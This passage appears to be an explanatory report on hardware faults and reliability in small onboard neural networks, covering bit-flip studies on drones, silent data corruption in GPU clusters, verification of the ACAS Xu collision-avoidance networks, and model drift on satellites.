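Flipping the first exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 128 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. Nearly all weights in a typical network are small enough to have a 0 in that position, and a single weight enlarged this way can outweigh everything else in its layer. In the 8-bit format, no single flip can change the weight by more than 1.28. Quantization, which made some classifiers more sensitive to fog, therefore protects a network against the worst kind of bit error. Other bit errors can still do harm, because a larger share of the bits matter in a short format. Most of the 32 floating-point bits belong to the fraction, and flipping one of the lower ones barely changes the weight.

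Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *RAPID-DNN*, measured how the position of a flipped bit affects five image classifiers. They stored the networks' numbers as 16-bit integers and gave each number a 10% chance of a flipped bit. When the flips hit only the lowest four bits, accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of normal. The next table shows the results for higher bits, with each network divided in the ordinary way between two simulated chips.

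| Network | Weights | Undisturbed | High bits flipped | Sign bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 1.2 million | 67.4% | 18.1% | 35.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 million | 84.4% | 72.8% | 74.7% |
| ResNet18 | 11.7 million | 85.2% | 67.8% | 57.9% |
| AlexNet | 61.1 million | 77.1% | 40.6% | 5.9% |
| VGG16 | 138.4 million | 87.9% | 74.4% | 57.8% |

A small network is not necessarily more fragile than a large one when the hardware fails. MobileNetV2, which was designed for phones, lost about 10 points when sign bits flipped, while AlexNet, which has 17 times as many weights, lost 71. However, the error rate in this test is extreme, and the order might change at realistic rates.

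The damage also depends on which layer has the errors. A 1% error rate in AlexNet's second layer alone lowered accuracy by an average of 58 points across several kinds of error. Debnath and colleagues used such measurements to decide which chip should run which layer. This raised accuracy under random bit flips by 9.8 points on average, but increased delay by 2.4% and energy use by 3.3%.

### One bit error per flight

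A drone that misclassifies a picture may not crash, because it may correct the mistake a moment later. Hsiao and colleagues therefore flipped a single bit during simulated flights and recorded whether the drone still reached its goal. In each of four environments, they ran 100 flights without errors and 300 with one error, which was in perception, planning or control (100 flights for each).

| Environment | No error | One bit error | With simple detector | With neural detector |
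|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm (no obstacles) | 100% | 97.3% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Sparse obstacles | 95.0% | 88.3% | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Factory | 100% | 91.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Dense obstacles | 85.0% | 75.3% | 83.0% | 84.7% |

One wrong bit caused between 3% and 10% of flights to fail, depending largely on the obstacles. A drone that strays from its path over an open field has many other ways to reach its goal, but among dense obstacles it may hit something or fail to find a way through. Some drones reached their goal only after long detours, and the slowest flights lasted 63% to 93% longer than without errors.

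Errors in perception mostly did little harm. The software divides space into small cubes and marks each one as free or occupied. If an error marks an occupied cube as free, the cubes around it still show the obstacle. The exception was the collision check, where one wrong value can cause a needless detour or hide a collision ahead. Planning and control have less redundancy, so a wrong waypoint or speed goes almost directly to the motors. In the sparse environment, such errors lengthened flights by up to 57% and lowered the success rate by up to 8 percentage points.

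Some drones use a single neural network that turns pictures directly into movements. The mild results for perception may not apply to these drones, because such a network has no separate map in which neighbouring cubes can make up for an error.

Hsiao and colleagues found a similar pattern whether they flipped bits on the desktop chip or the onboard chip. The onboard chip was slower, but nothing in the results suggests that a given error did more damage there. The test doesn't measure how often errors happen, because the researchers deliberately introduced one into every flight in the error group.

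A real hardware fault may also do more than flip a single bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a GPU, the type of processor that runs most large AI models. In more than three million hours of simulator time, fewer than half of the bit-flip errors changed only one bit. Other faults turned results into zero, infinity or an invalid number. Experiments that flip one bit, like those in *MAVFI*, may therefore understate the harm of a real fault.

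### Why a small drone can't simply carry three computers

The classic protection is triple redundancy. Three processors do the same calculation, and if one result differs, the system uses the result that the other two share. Comparing the results of only two processors can reveal an error, but not which result is right.

On a drone, the extra processors add weight, draw power and need cooling. Hsiao and colleagues estimated the effect on flight time with a speed model of the same kind as Krishnan's. In their simulations, flights with triple redundancy took 1.06 times as long as flights with software protection on a larger drone, and 1.91 times as long on the small DJI Spark. When the delay is short, the safe speed is close to √(2ad), so acceleration must fall to a quarter for the safe speed to halve. If the Spark's flights took longer because it flew more slowly, it must have lost almost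 three quarters of its acceleration.

Checking for values that make no sense takes less computation. A drone's position and speed change smoothly, so a sudden jump probably comes from an error. The two detectors in the table above monitor the values that perception, planning and control pass to one another. They use only the sign and exponent bits, because errors in the fraction rarely matter, and track how much each value has changed since the last reading.

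The simple detector keeps a running average M of these changes and a measure of their spread. After the k-th reading x, it updates the average by

new M = old M + (x − old M)/k.

If a change is too many standard deviations from the average, the software repeats that stage's calculation. This usually gives the right answer, because the error in these tests occurred only once.

The neural detector is a tiny network trained in a hundred error-free environments on how the values normally vary together. It compresses them to three numbers, reconstructs them and raises an alarm if the reconstruction is too far off. It can therefore detect a speed that would be normal by itself but doesn't fit the planned path. After an alarm, the software repeats only the control step, which takes about half a millisecond. An alarm from the simple detector can require the software to build a new map, which takes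 289 milliseconds. As a result, the neural detector added at most 0.0062% to the computing time, compared with up to 2.2% for the simple one.

In every environment, the neural detector prevented more than 90% of the failures caused by bit errors. The drone still took some detours among dense obstacles, because it makes so many sharp turns there that an error stands out less. Both detectors also rely on the second calculation being correct, but a chip with a permanently faulty memory cell may repeat the same mistake.

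### Lower voltage, less energy and more errors

*BERRY* (Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2023) deals with permanent errors. A chip's energy use falls with the square of its voltage, so lowering the voltage slightly saves a lot of energy. Below a certain voltage, however, the weakest memory cells stop storing their bits reliably. The number of bad cells grows exponentially as the voltage falls further, and their positions differ from chip to chip.

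Standard protections don't help much here. Repeating a calculation reads the same bad memory cells again. Error-correcting memory can repair only a limited number of wrong bits in each group, and at low voltage a group may contain several.

The energy saving helps a drone mainly by reducing its weight. In the simulations, the computer of the Crazyflie, a 27-gram drone, used only 6.5% of the total power, but a cooler chip needs a smaller heatsink. Lowering the voltage cut the heatsink from 3.26 to 1.22 grams, which raised acceleration from 6.37 to 7.56 m/s² and safe speed from 4.91 to 5.43 m/s. As a result, the drone finished its flight sooner and used less energy in the air.

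Wan and colleagues tested this with a small neural network that had learned by trial and error to choose among 25 movements. It had 1.1 MB of weights, stored as 8-bit numbers. They trained a second version, BERRY, to cope with bit errors. At each training step, the software calculated one correction with intact weights and another with randomly flipped bits, then applied both. The table shows how often the drone reached its goal, averaged over 500 patterns of bad cells.

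| Wrong bits | Standard network | BERRY |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| 0.01% | 84.0% | 88.6% |
| 0.05% | 78.2% | 86.6% |
| 0.1% | 69.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5% | 48.6% | 79.2% |
| 1% | 33.0% | 74.8% |

An error rate of 1% means about 88,000 wrong bits in 1.1 MB. No sensible designer would choose that rate, because even with BERRY the drone takes so many detours that it completes about a fifth fewer missions per battery charge than at normal voltage. At the best setting, with an error rate of about 0.025%, BERRY succeeded as often as the standard network did without errors, used 15.6% less energy per flight and completed 18.5% more missions per charge. The standard network would have lost between 4 and 10 points at that setting, which is a more realistic measure of its weakness than the fall to 33%.

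A drone can also continue training on its own chip and learn to work around that chip's bad cells. At a still lower voltage, this raised a DJI Tello's success rate from 63.8% to 84.8%. The training used 2,711 joules, not counting the energy for flying, and saved about 10 joules per flight compared with ordinary BERRY at its best voltage. The drone would have to fly about 260 times to save as much energy as the training used.

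Training with errors could fail if the errors in use differ from those in training. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) found this problem on analog chips, which calculate with physical quantities such as electric charge. Training with noise was the best protection it compared, but only while the noise stayed similar, and a change in temperature was enough to alter the noise. Training with digital errors, as in BERRY, seems less sensitive to such differences. A version trained with 0.5% wrong bits still succeeded 77.2% of the time with 0.74% wrong bits in a pattern measured on one chip, and 81.8% of the time with 0.32% wrong bits in the pattern from another chip, whose bad cells lay in columns.

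Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist attacks, may make it more vulnerable to hardware faults. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of a small digit-recognition model as more of their weights became stuck at zero. The adversarially trained version began to lose accuracy earlier, and the gap became clear once more than 20% of the weights had failed. The paper's explanation, which it did not test directly, is that faults easily disrupt the finely tuned boundary between categories that this training produces.

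The effect of pruning was much less clear. With 40% of the remaining weights stuck at zero, the unpruned network read 70% of the digits correctly, the network with 40% of its weights pruned read 94%, and the one with 80% pruned read 72%. But the unpruned result had a standard deviation of 31 points across only five runs, so we can't tell from these averages which pruning level is best. A weight stuck at zero is also a fairly mild fault compared with one that suddenly becomes very large.

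### Silent errors in data centres

A drone's computer may be more exposed to bit errors than a server, partly because servers have error-correcting memory and many small boards lack it. Some small boards do have it, so a buyer has to check the particular board. Hsiao and colleagues left memory faults out of their tests because NVIDIA's TX2 and Xavier boards have error-correcting memory.

Error-correcting memory also protects only part of a chip. *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics*, from Amazon, notes that data-centre accelerators have blocks without this protection. The circuits that add and multiply can produce a wrong result, and the memory then stores it without detecting an error.

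ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, checked calculations while training large language models. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 cases of silent data corruption and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. That is about one case per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or one every eight days in a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. All the cases came from permanent defects, and most raised no alarm in the training software. The defects were also erratic. In 50 runs of a small training program on one faulty GPU, only one run went wrong.

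Other operators report similar rates. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites one case of silent data corruption every one to two weeks in Google's clusters. A cluster of 16,000 GPUs at Meta had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, and 1.4% of the failures were silent GPU errors, or about one every eight days. New types of chip can bring new problems. Meta's *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent data corruption among the faults the company had to solve when it began training on AMD's MI350X.

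Zheng, Wang and colleagues also examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance. Tests revealed a quarter of the defects before the GPUs entered service, but 40% appeared only after about a year. The chips' manufacturer suspects that heavy use slowly changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Ordinary stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, but Lei and colleagues report that NVIDIA's own diagnostic tool misses only about 30%.

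If a drone's chip failed at the rate Lei and colleagues measured, a drone flying an hour a day would have a silent error about once every 5,000 years. The true rate could be much higher. Debnath and colleagues argue that low voltage, heat and ageing make small chips more prone to faults, but they injected the errors in their experiments and did not count natural ones. Server GPUs also wear out, because they run under heavy load for months. The figures therefore don't establish that a drone's chip fails more often than a server's.

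Servers and drones differ more clearly in how they can recover from an error. ByteDance can repeat a suspicious calculation on a healthy GPU, remove the faulty one and restart training from a saved copy. Lei and colleagues' checks slow training by less than 1%. A drone has no second, identical processor on board and can't undo its movement since the error. Repeating a calculation, as in *MAVFI*, helps only if the drone notices the error in time and the fault doesn't recur.

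### The Airbus A320 recall

Regulators take a possible error of this kind seriously even when no AI is involved, as a recent aviation case shows. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to New Jersey suddenly lost height. At least 15 people were injured and the crew made an emergency landing in Florida, according to The Air Current, an aviation news site. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) said its analysis of a recent event had shown that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Radiation can flip bits in a chip, and the problem is worse for satellites. Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, reported that a software fix might affect about 6,000 jets.

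The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency order the same day about the elevator aileron computer, which helps move the control surfaces that tilt the aircraft. Airlines had to replace or modify one version of this computer, L104, before the next flight, which usually meant switching to version L103+. EASA feared that, in the worst case, the elevator could move violently enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

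Regulators have been more cautious about the cause than Airbus was. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, still calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor", based on a preliminary assessment by Airbus, and doesn't mention radiation. It also says the aircraft briefly lost a limited amount of height and the rest of the flight was uneventful, which fits poorly with the injuries and the emergency landing. Researchers quoted in the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025) saw a strong resemblance to a Qantas accident in 2008, but also wanted to know more about the event.

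The recall was also smaller than early headlines suggested. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the American version of the order, covers 2,007 aircraft but estimates that only about 550 needed the change, at three hours of work each. Since the remedy was another version of the same computer, the weakness was probably in how the L104 version protected its data. An airliner's size and budget had not prevented that weakness.

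## An aircraft collision-avoidance table compressed into small networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it looks up the position of a nearby aircraft in a large table and advises the drone to turn or carry on. The table is too large for the computers in many existing aircraft, and certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. In 2016, Kyle Julian and colleagues therefore proposed replacing an early version of the table with a neural network, which the team later split into 45 small ones. Researchers could compare these networks with the original table, and the networks were small enough to allow mathematical proofs about their behaviour.

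### From a 2 GB table to 45 networks

The system describes an encounter with seven numbers: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose their vertical separation, and the previous advice. It can give five answers: "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is necessary, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn by 3 degrees per second.

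The table holds a score for each answer at every point in a grid of possible encounters, and the system chooses the answer with the best score. The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Its designers thinned it out by a factor of 180, which still left 120 million grid points with five scores each, or more than 2 GB. An older aircraft computer could handle about 120 MB, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018).

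Their first network had about 600,000 weights and took up 2.4 MB. The two best scores at a grid point are often close together, so a small error can reverse their order. With ordinary training, the network matched the table's turning advice only 72–74% of the time. The team then added a larger penalty for errors that could change the order of the scores, which raised the match to 90–94%. Over the whole grid, where most points call for no turn, the network disagreed with the table at 2% of the points, or about 2.4 million.

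The network was also 50 times slower than the table. With up to 30 intruder aircraft nearby, the system may need hundreds of calculations in a second. Pruning didn't help enough, because removing 60% of the connections doubled the errors. Julian and colleagues instead divided the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of five previous answers and nine time intervals, and trained a small network on each part. Only one network has to run for a given encounter. Together the networks need about as much memory as the single network did, and they are slightly faster than the table.

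In 10 million simulated encounters, the table allowed 1.47 near collisions per 10,000 encounters and the first set of 45 networks allowed 1.85. Part of the increase came from a penalty in the table that applied inside a narrow band of positions and stopped abruptly at its edge. A network's output changes continuously, so the networks made errors around that edge. The team took the penalty out of the training data and added it back afterwards with a formula. After this and another change to the training, the networks allowed 1.45 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, slightly fewer than the table, but they reversed the direction of a turn a little more often.

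### How a ReLU splits the problem in two

Even 10 million simulations don't cover every possible encounter. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) set out to prove statements about every input in a given range. Each of its 45 networks took only five inputs, because the previous advice and the time interval determine which network runs. Each network had 300 units in six layers, and the whole set took up less than 3 MB.

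A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds them up. It then applies a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A unit is active if its sum is positive and inactive if it is negative. If we knew the state of every unit, the network would be a linear formula, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, could check whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output. But each unit can be in either state, so every additional unit doubles the number of linear problems to check. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits.

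A network with one input x and two units shows how this works. The first unit computes ReLU(x), the second computes ReLU(−x), and the output y is their sum. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x lies between −1 and 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so looking at the units separately shows only that y is at most 2. Splitting the problem at x = 0 proves the bound, because at most one unit is nonzero on each side and y is therefore at most 1.

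| First unit | Second unit | Possible inputs | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
| Active | Active | only 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | only 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output never exceeds 1, which proves the statement. The last two rows add nothing, because the second unit is always inactive when x is positive. If the statement covered only inputs from 0.2 to 1, both units would have a fixed state and we wouldn't need to split the problem.

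Reluplex uses such shortcuts and puts off splitting. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on the same little network by searching for an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output of at least 0.5. The algorithm starts with every value at 0 and raises the output to 0.5. To make the sum correct, it raises the first unit's output to 0.5 as well. The unit's input is still 0, which no longer matches its output, so the algorithm raises that input too, and then x. The second unit now receives −0.5 and correctly gives 0. All the values are now consistent, so the algorithm has found an answer, x = 0.5, without splitting. Reluplex splits a unit only after repairing it five times.

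On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the units often determined the state of all the others. A tenth of 300 units gives at most 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion, and the algorithm can rule out most of them in large groups. A tenth of a million units would give up to 2^100,000 combinations. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Before Reluplex, specialised tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

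### One property that held and one that failed

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. One is that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when a fast intruder is straight ahead, flying towards the drone and between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away (about 460 to 550 metres). Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applies, in about 11 minutes per network.

Another property concerns a drone that was last advised to make a weak left turn and is far above or below the intruder. In a certain range of positions, the network should advise either continuing the weak left turn or "clear of conflict". After 11 hours and more than 116,000 splits, Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. The table gave different advice there, so compression had introduced the error. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the team planned to retrain the network.

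A network that fails a property isn't always dangerous. In 35 networks, the advice "clear of conflict" could get the worst score even though the intruder was slow and far away. The researchers decided this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice.

Reluplex can also measure how much noise a network tolerates. Katz and colleagues used it to check whether small changes to the inputs could alter the advice in five encounters. In three, no change of up to 0.1 per input could. In the other two, a change of 0.05 was enough. If the inputs were rescaled to a range of 1, as in Julian and colleagues' training, 0.05 is a twentieth of the full range. Five encounters are too few to describe the whole system, but each result covers every combination of errors within the limit, which a test with random noise can't do.

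### Searching backwards from a collision

All these checks concern a single answer from a single network. In flight, the drone turns, the geometry changes, and a second later the system gives new advice, possibly from another network. Bak and Tran (2022) examined this closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that follows advice instantly, constant speeds and an intruder that flies straight. A safe system should at least avoid collisions under these favourable conditions.

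They started with every possible near collision, in which the aircraft have lost their vertical separation and are within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other horizontally. They divided these situations into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading and previous advice. For each group, the search went as follows:

1. Calculate where both aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the last advice.
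2. Round those earlier positions, speeds and headings to a grid, and run the networks at each grid point.
3. Keep only the points where a network would really have given that advice.
4. Repeat from these points, one second further back each time.

If no points remain, no flight can lead to that group of collisions. If the search reaches a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a path from a normal start to a collision. Because the rounding could have created a false path, Bak and Tran replayed the flight with the original networks and no rounding. If the replay was safe, they made the grid finer and searched again.

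The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, the system told a slow drone to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but the drone couldn't get out of the way in time. In another, the intruder was approaching from behind and the drone was already moving clear of its path. The system told the drone to turn back into that path, causing a collision that would not have happened otherwise.

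A third collision occurred after 159 seconds of flight. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the measured direction of the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

They also proved, in 32 minutes, that no collision was possible when the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h), although the proof applies to the version with rounded inputs. At 964 feet per second, the original networks could still cause a collision.

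### Why single answers looked safe

The head-on property that Reluplex proved shows that a network's advice can be correct but come far too late. The property covers intruders at most 1,800 feet away, with a closing speed of at least 1,940 feet per second. If the two aircraft are at the same altitude and on a direct collision course, they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the drone only about 7 metres sideways in that time. Checking that single answer can't show whether earlier advice should have prevented the situation.

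Random simulations can find such failures, but not efficiently. When Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million flights at a constant altitude difference of zero, an average of 17 ended in a collision. When the altitude difference was shrinking, they found an average of one collision in about 21 million flights. The fastest drone in any of those collisions flew at 343 feet per second, so the simulations missed the collision at 964 feet per second.

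These results concern a research prototype. The ACAS Xu controller developed by the standards body RTCA uses lookup tables, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), and the 45 networks are a proposed alternative. Bak and Tran didn't test the original table, so we can't tell how many of the collisions come from compression. A slow drone might not escape a fast intruder even if it followed the table's advice. The 2% disagreement and the failed weak-left property are firmer evidence of compression errors because both come from comparing the networks directly with the table.

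The small size of the networks made these errors easier to find. Reluplex depended on the low number of units. Bak and Tran's method only has to run the networks, so it works with any type or size, but it needs a small number of inputs because a grid that is manageable over five inputs becomes unmanageable over the thousands of pixels in a camera picture. The method is therefore much less helpful for a drone that steers by camera, even if its network is small.

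### How large a network can be verified in 2026

Verification has become much faster since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools each solved all 186 tasks from the ten ACAS Xu properties, with a limit of 116 seconds per task. Reluplex had run out of time on five of these tasks, which came from two of the properties.

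The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a graphics processor to calculate upper and lower limits for every unit in the network, and splits the problem only where the limits are too loose. Two researchers created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. The table shows the best result of any tool on selected tasks. "Refuted" means that the tool found an input that violates the property.

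| Network | Weights | Tasks | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 39 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign readers with mostly one-bit weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |

The number of weights alone is a poor measure of how hard a task is. VGG16 has 10,000 times as many weights as an ACAS Xu network, but each of its tasks concerns small changes to one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel, whereas an ACAS Xu property can cover every position and speed in a large region of the sky. Nobody has proved that VGG16 recognises trucks in general, and it isn't clear how to write down such a property.

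The traffic-sign readers are the most relevant to small devices, because their designers limited most of the weights to −1 or 1 to save memory and energy. The tools found a small change that fooled the network in 36 of the 45 tasks and proved robustness in none. This doesn't show that one-bit weights caused the weakness, since the competition didn't include full-precision versions of the same networks.

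Networks trained to be robust can also be hard to verify. For another set of 60 tasks, the organisers used image classifiers trained for provable robustness and deliberately included many hard cases. The best tool solved 38 of the 60 tasks.

Tools that check a network's single answers can also help check the closed loop if engineers build the physics into the network. One set of 80 tasks combined a controller for a simplified quadrotor drone with a small network that imitates the drone's motion. The tools had to check whether the controller keeps bringing the drone back towards a stable state. Two tools solved all 80 tasks, proving 68 and refuting 12. These results apply to the real drone only to the extent that the network imitates its motion accurately.

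A proof about a network may also not hold on the chip that runs it. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but a processor rounds every result. Ladner and colleagues had to set special rules for cases where a tiny rounding difference changed the answer. Engineers who quantize a network after verifying it would have to verify it again. The tools also have bugs, and the fourth-placed one gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid example.

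### Safety nets and other runtime checks

Engineers can store corrections for a network's known errors and apply them during flight, instead of proving that the network makes no errors. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) tested this method, called a safety net, in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, using simplified, open-source relatives of the ACAS X systems. They ran each network at every grid point of the original table and saved the correct answer wherever the network was wrong. In use, the system checks this small table of saved answers first and runs the network only if it finds no entry. The combination therefore always gives the same advice as the full table at the grid points.

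A more accurate network needs a smaller table of corrections, but a larger network takes up more memory. Networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units each were the best compromise, and they got at least 97% of the grid points right. The network and its corrections together were almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal advice, and more than 10 times smaller for vertical advice.

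A real encounter usually falls between grid points, where this guarantee doesn't apply unless the system rounds its measurements to the grid. An earlier safety net for ACAS Xu, which Christensen and colleagues also describe, avoided this gap by using verification tools to check whole regions between the grid points and storing the table's answer for any region that couldn't be confirmed. The corrections needed only 162 kB, but the network took up 122 MB, and the check covered only aircraft at the same altitude with fixed speeds. The full ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones, and neither version has yet been shown to work at that scale.

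*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) adds a step that changes a network's answer whenever that answer would violate a listed property. The step guaranteed the relevant properties for all 45 ACAS Xu networks. But like the properties Reluplex tested, each of these covers only a single answer, so the correction wouldn't necessarily prevent the collisions that Bak and Tran found. A safety net may not prevent them either, because it reproduces the table's advice exactly, including any advice that leads to a collision.

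Bak and Tran suggest keeping the rounding step from their search in the finished system. The network would then receive only a limited number of inputs and behave like a large table, without needing as much memory. Its advice would be slightly less precise, but engineers could check the whole closed loop for collisions before the first flight.

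## Drift in models on satellites and other remote devices

Engineers could compare the ACAS Xu networks with the table they replaced, but a model for a satellite's camera has no such reference. When training starts, there are often no pictures from the camera in orbit, so the model has to learn from another satellite's pictures. After launch, the camera's pictures can drift further from the training data, and no engineer can reach the computer.

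### A cloud detector trained before its camera flew

The European Space Agency (ESA) launched Φ-sat-1 in September 2020. According to Giuffrida, Fanucci and Meoni (2021), in *The Φ-Sat-1 mission*, it was the first satellite to run a deep neural network on a dedicated AI chip. It was a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard 10-centimetre cubes, and it had six of them. Its camera, HyperScout-2, recorded many narrow bands of colour and produced more data than the satellite could send to Earth. The network detected pictures full of cloud so that the satellite could discard them. Capogrosso and Magno (2026), in *TinyML Enhances CubeSat Mission Capabilities*, report that discarding them reduced the transmitted data by up to 30%.

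*CloudScout* (2020) describes what the designers gave up to fit the network on the chip, Intel's Myriad 2. The chip's software accepted at most three colour bands, so they used only three of the 13 in their training pictures. The chip had 121 MB for intermediate results, which limited each picture to 512 × 512 pixels. The chip calculated with 16-bit numbers, so they simulated the rounding during training. They limited the network to 5 MB so that they could send new versions over a slow link, and the finished network took up 2.1 MB. The network gave one answer for the whole picture, "cloudy" if clouds covered at least 70% of it. Each answer took a third of a second, at 1.8 watts.

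HyperScout-2 was new, so the team imitated its pictures using 21,546 pictures from Sentinel-2, a pair of larger ESA satellites. They converted the brightness values to the kind that HyperScout-2 measures, lowered the resolution and added a noisy copy of every picture. They also doubled the training penalty for calling a clear picture cloudy, because the satellite would permanently delete that picture.

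*CloudScout* reports that the network reached 92% accuracy, with 1% false alarms, on all 43,092 pictures. These would include the training pictures, so the results may overstate the network's performance. On 24 difficult pictures, it got 16 right. It mistook ice for cloud, and it gave a picture completely covered by fog a 1% probability of being cloudy. All of these were Sentinel-2 pictures, so neither result measures how well the network performed on pictures from its own camera. To check that, the satellite at first saved every picture with the network's decision, as AIwire (2020) reported, and researchers on the ground reviewed the decisions. The team also planned to retrain the network on pictures from orbit.

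### A flood model that failed on its own satellite

On another mission, the change of camera made a model useless. *In-orbit demonstration of a re-trainable machine learning payload for processing optical imagery* (Mateo-Garcia, Veitch-Michaelis and colleagues, 2023) describes a flood-mapping network on a satellite that the company D-Orbit launched in June 2021. The team had trained the network on Sentinel-2 pictures, which had carefully calibrated colours and a resolution of 10 metres per pixel. The satellite's own camera was closer to a webcam, with no calibration and a resolution of about a kilometre per pixel. The maps the network made from its pictures were mostly random noise.

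The team first tried two fixes that required no new labelled pictures: matching the colours of the two cameras and retraining the network on coarser Sentinel-2 pictures. Neither worked well enough. They then downloaded four pictures from the satellite, marked water, land and cloud by hand, and cut them into 5,048 overlapping tiles. Networks trained on three of the pictures and tested on the fourth were about as accurate as the original ones were on Sentinel-2. Starting the training from the Sentinel-2 weights instead of random ones made little difference.

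Four pictures can't cover every season and landscape, and the camera's images differed from the training data from the first day, so this was a sudden shift rather than drift. But the repair shows that small models are easier to upload. The mission accepted less than 500 KB per upload, so the team chose a network with 260,000 weights, about half a megabyte, over U-Net, a common design that takes up 15 MB.

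### Radiation and temperature

SpIRIT, a CubeSat from the University of Melbourne, went into orbit in December 2023 with nine cameras and an NVIDIA Jetson Nano. The Jetson Nano is a computer board with 4 GB of memory and was not designed for space. *Mitigating Challenges of the Space Environment for Onboard Artificial Intelligence* (Ortiz del Castillo, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 3-millimetre aluminium frame shields the board, keeping its expected radiation dose over two years to a tenth of what it can safely take.

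A shield this thin doesn't stop every particle, and a single one can flip a bit. So every minute the software calculates a short fingerprint of each important file and its backup. If a fingerprint has changed, the software replaces the damaged copy with the intact one. Extra copies of a file add no weight, unlike extra computers. The method doesn't protect numbers in working memory, so the team planned to keep the computer off over the poles and the South Atlantic, where radiation is strongest.

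Cooling fins don't work in a vacuum, because there is no air to carry the heat away. On SpIRIT, the frame conducts heat from the board to the rest of the satellite. In simulations, the board stayed between −21 and −14 °C when idle and reached no more than 29 °C when working, within its limits of −25 and 97 °C. In a ten-hour test on the ground, it reached 43 °C.

STP-H7-CASPR, an experiment on the International Space Station, also had to keep its camera's temperature steady. *CASPR*, by Roffe, Schwarz and colleagues, lists six heaters for the optics, 15 layers of insulation and radiation-hardened power converters. Such heaters reduce drift before it reaches the model, because lenses stay in focus at a steady temperature, but they use electricity that a small satellite may not have. The mission's debrief, *Onboard AI at the Orbital Edge* (2026), names radiation and heat over a four-year lifetime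 as the main challenges.

Austin, Major and colleagues sent processors with four redundant copies to the space station for 13 months, and radiation still caused a number of faults. The chips' wiring is stored in memory, so one flipped bit can change the circuit as well as the data.

### Why training takes more memory than running

Further training on the device can correct a model that no longer fits its pictures, but it usually takes far more memory than running the model. Training works backwards from the error at the output and calculates how much each weight contributed to it. That contribution depends on the value the weight multiplied, so the computer has to keep every layer's input until the calculation gets back to that layer. When the model is only running, the computer can overwrite a layer's input as soon as it has calculated that layer's output.

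A layer's output can take much more memory than its weights. Suppose a network has ten identical layers, each with 64 input channels and 64 filters, and the image stays at 256 × 256 pixels throughout. If each filter has 3 × 3 weights per input channel, a layer has 36,864 weights, which take 0.15 MB at 32 bits each. Its output has 4.2 million values, which take 16.8 MB.

| | Running | Training on one picture |
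|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.5 MB | 1.5 MB |
| Intermediate values | 33.6 MB (two layers at a time) | 168 MB (all ten layers) |
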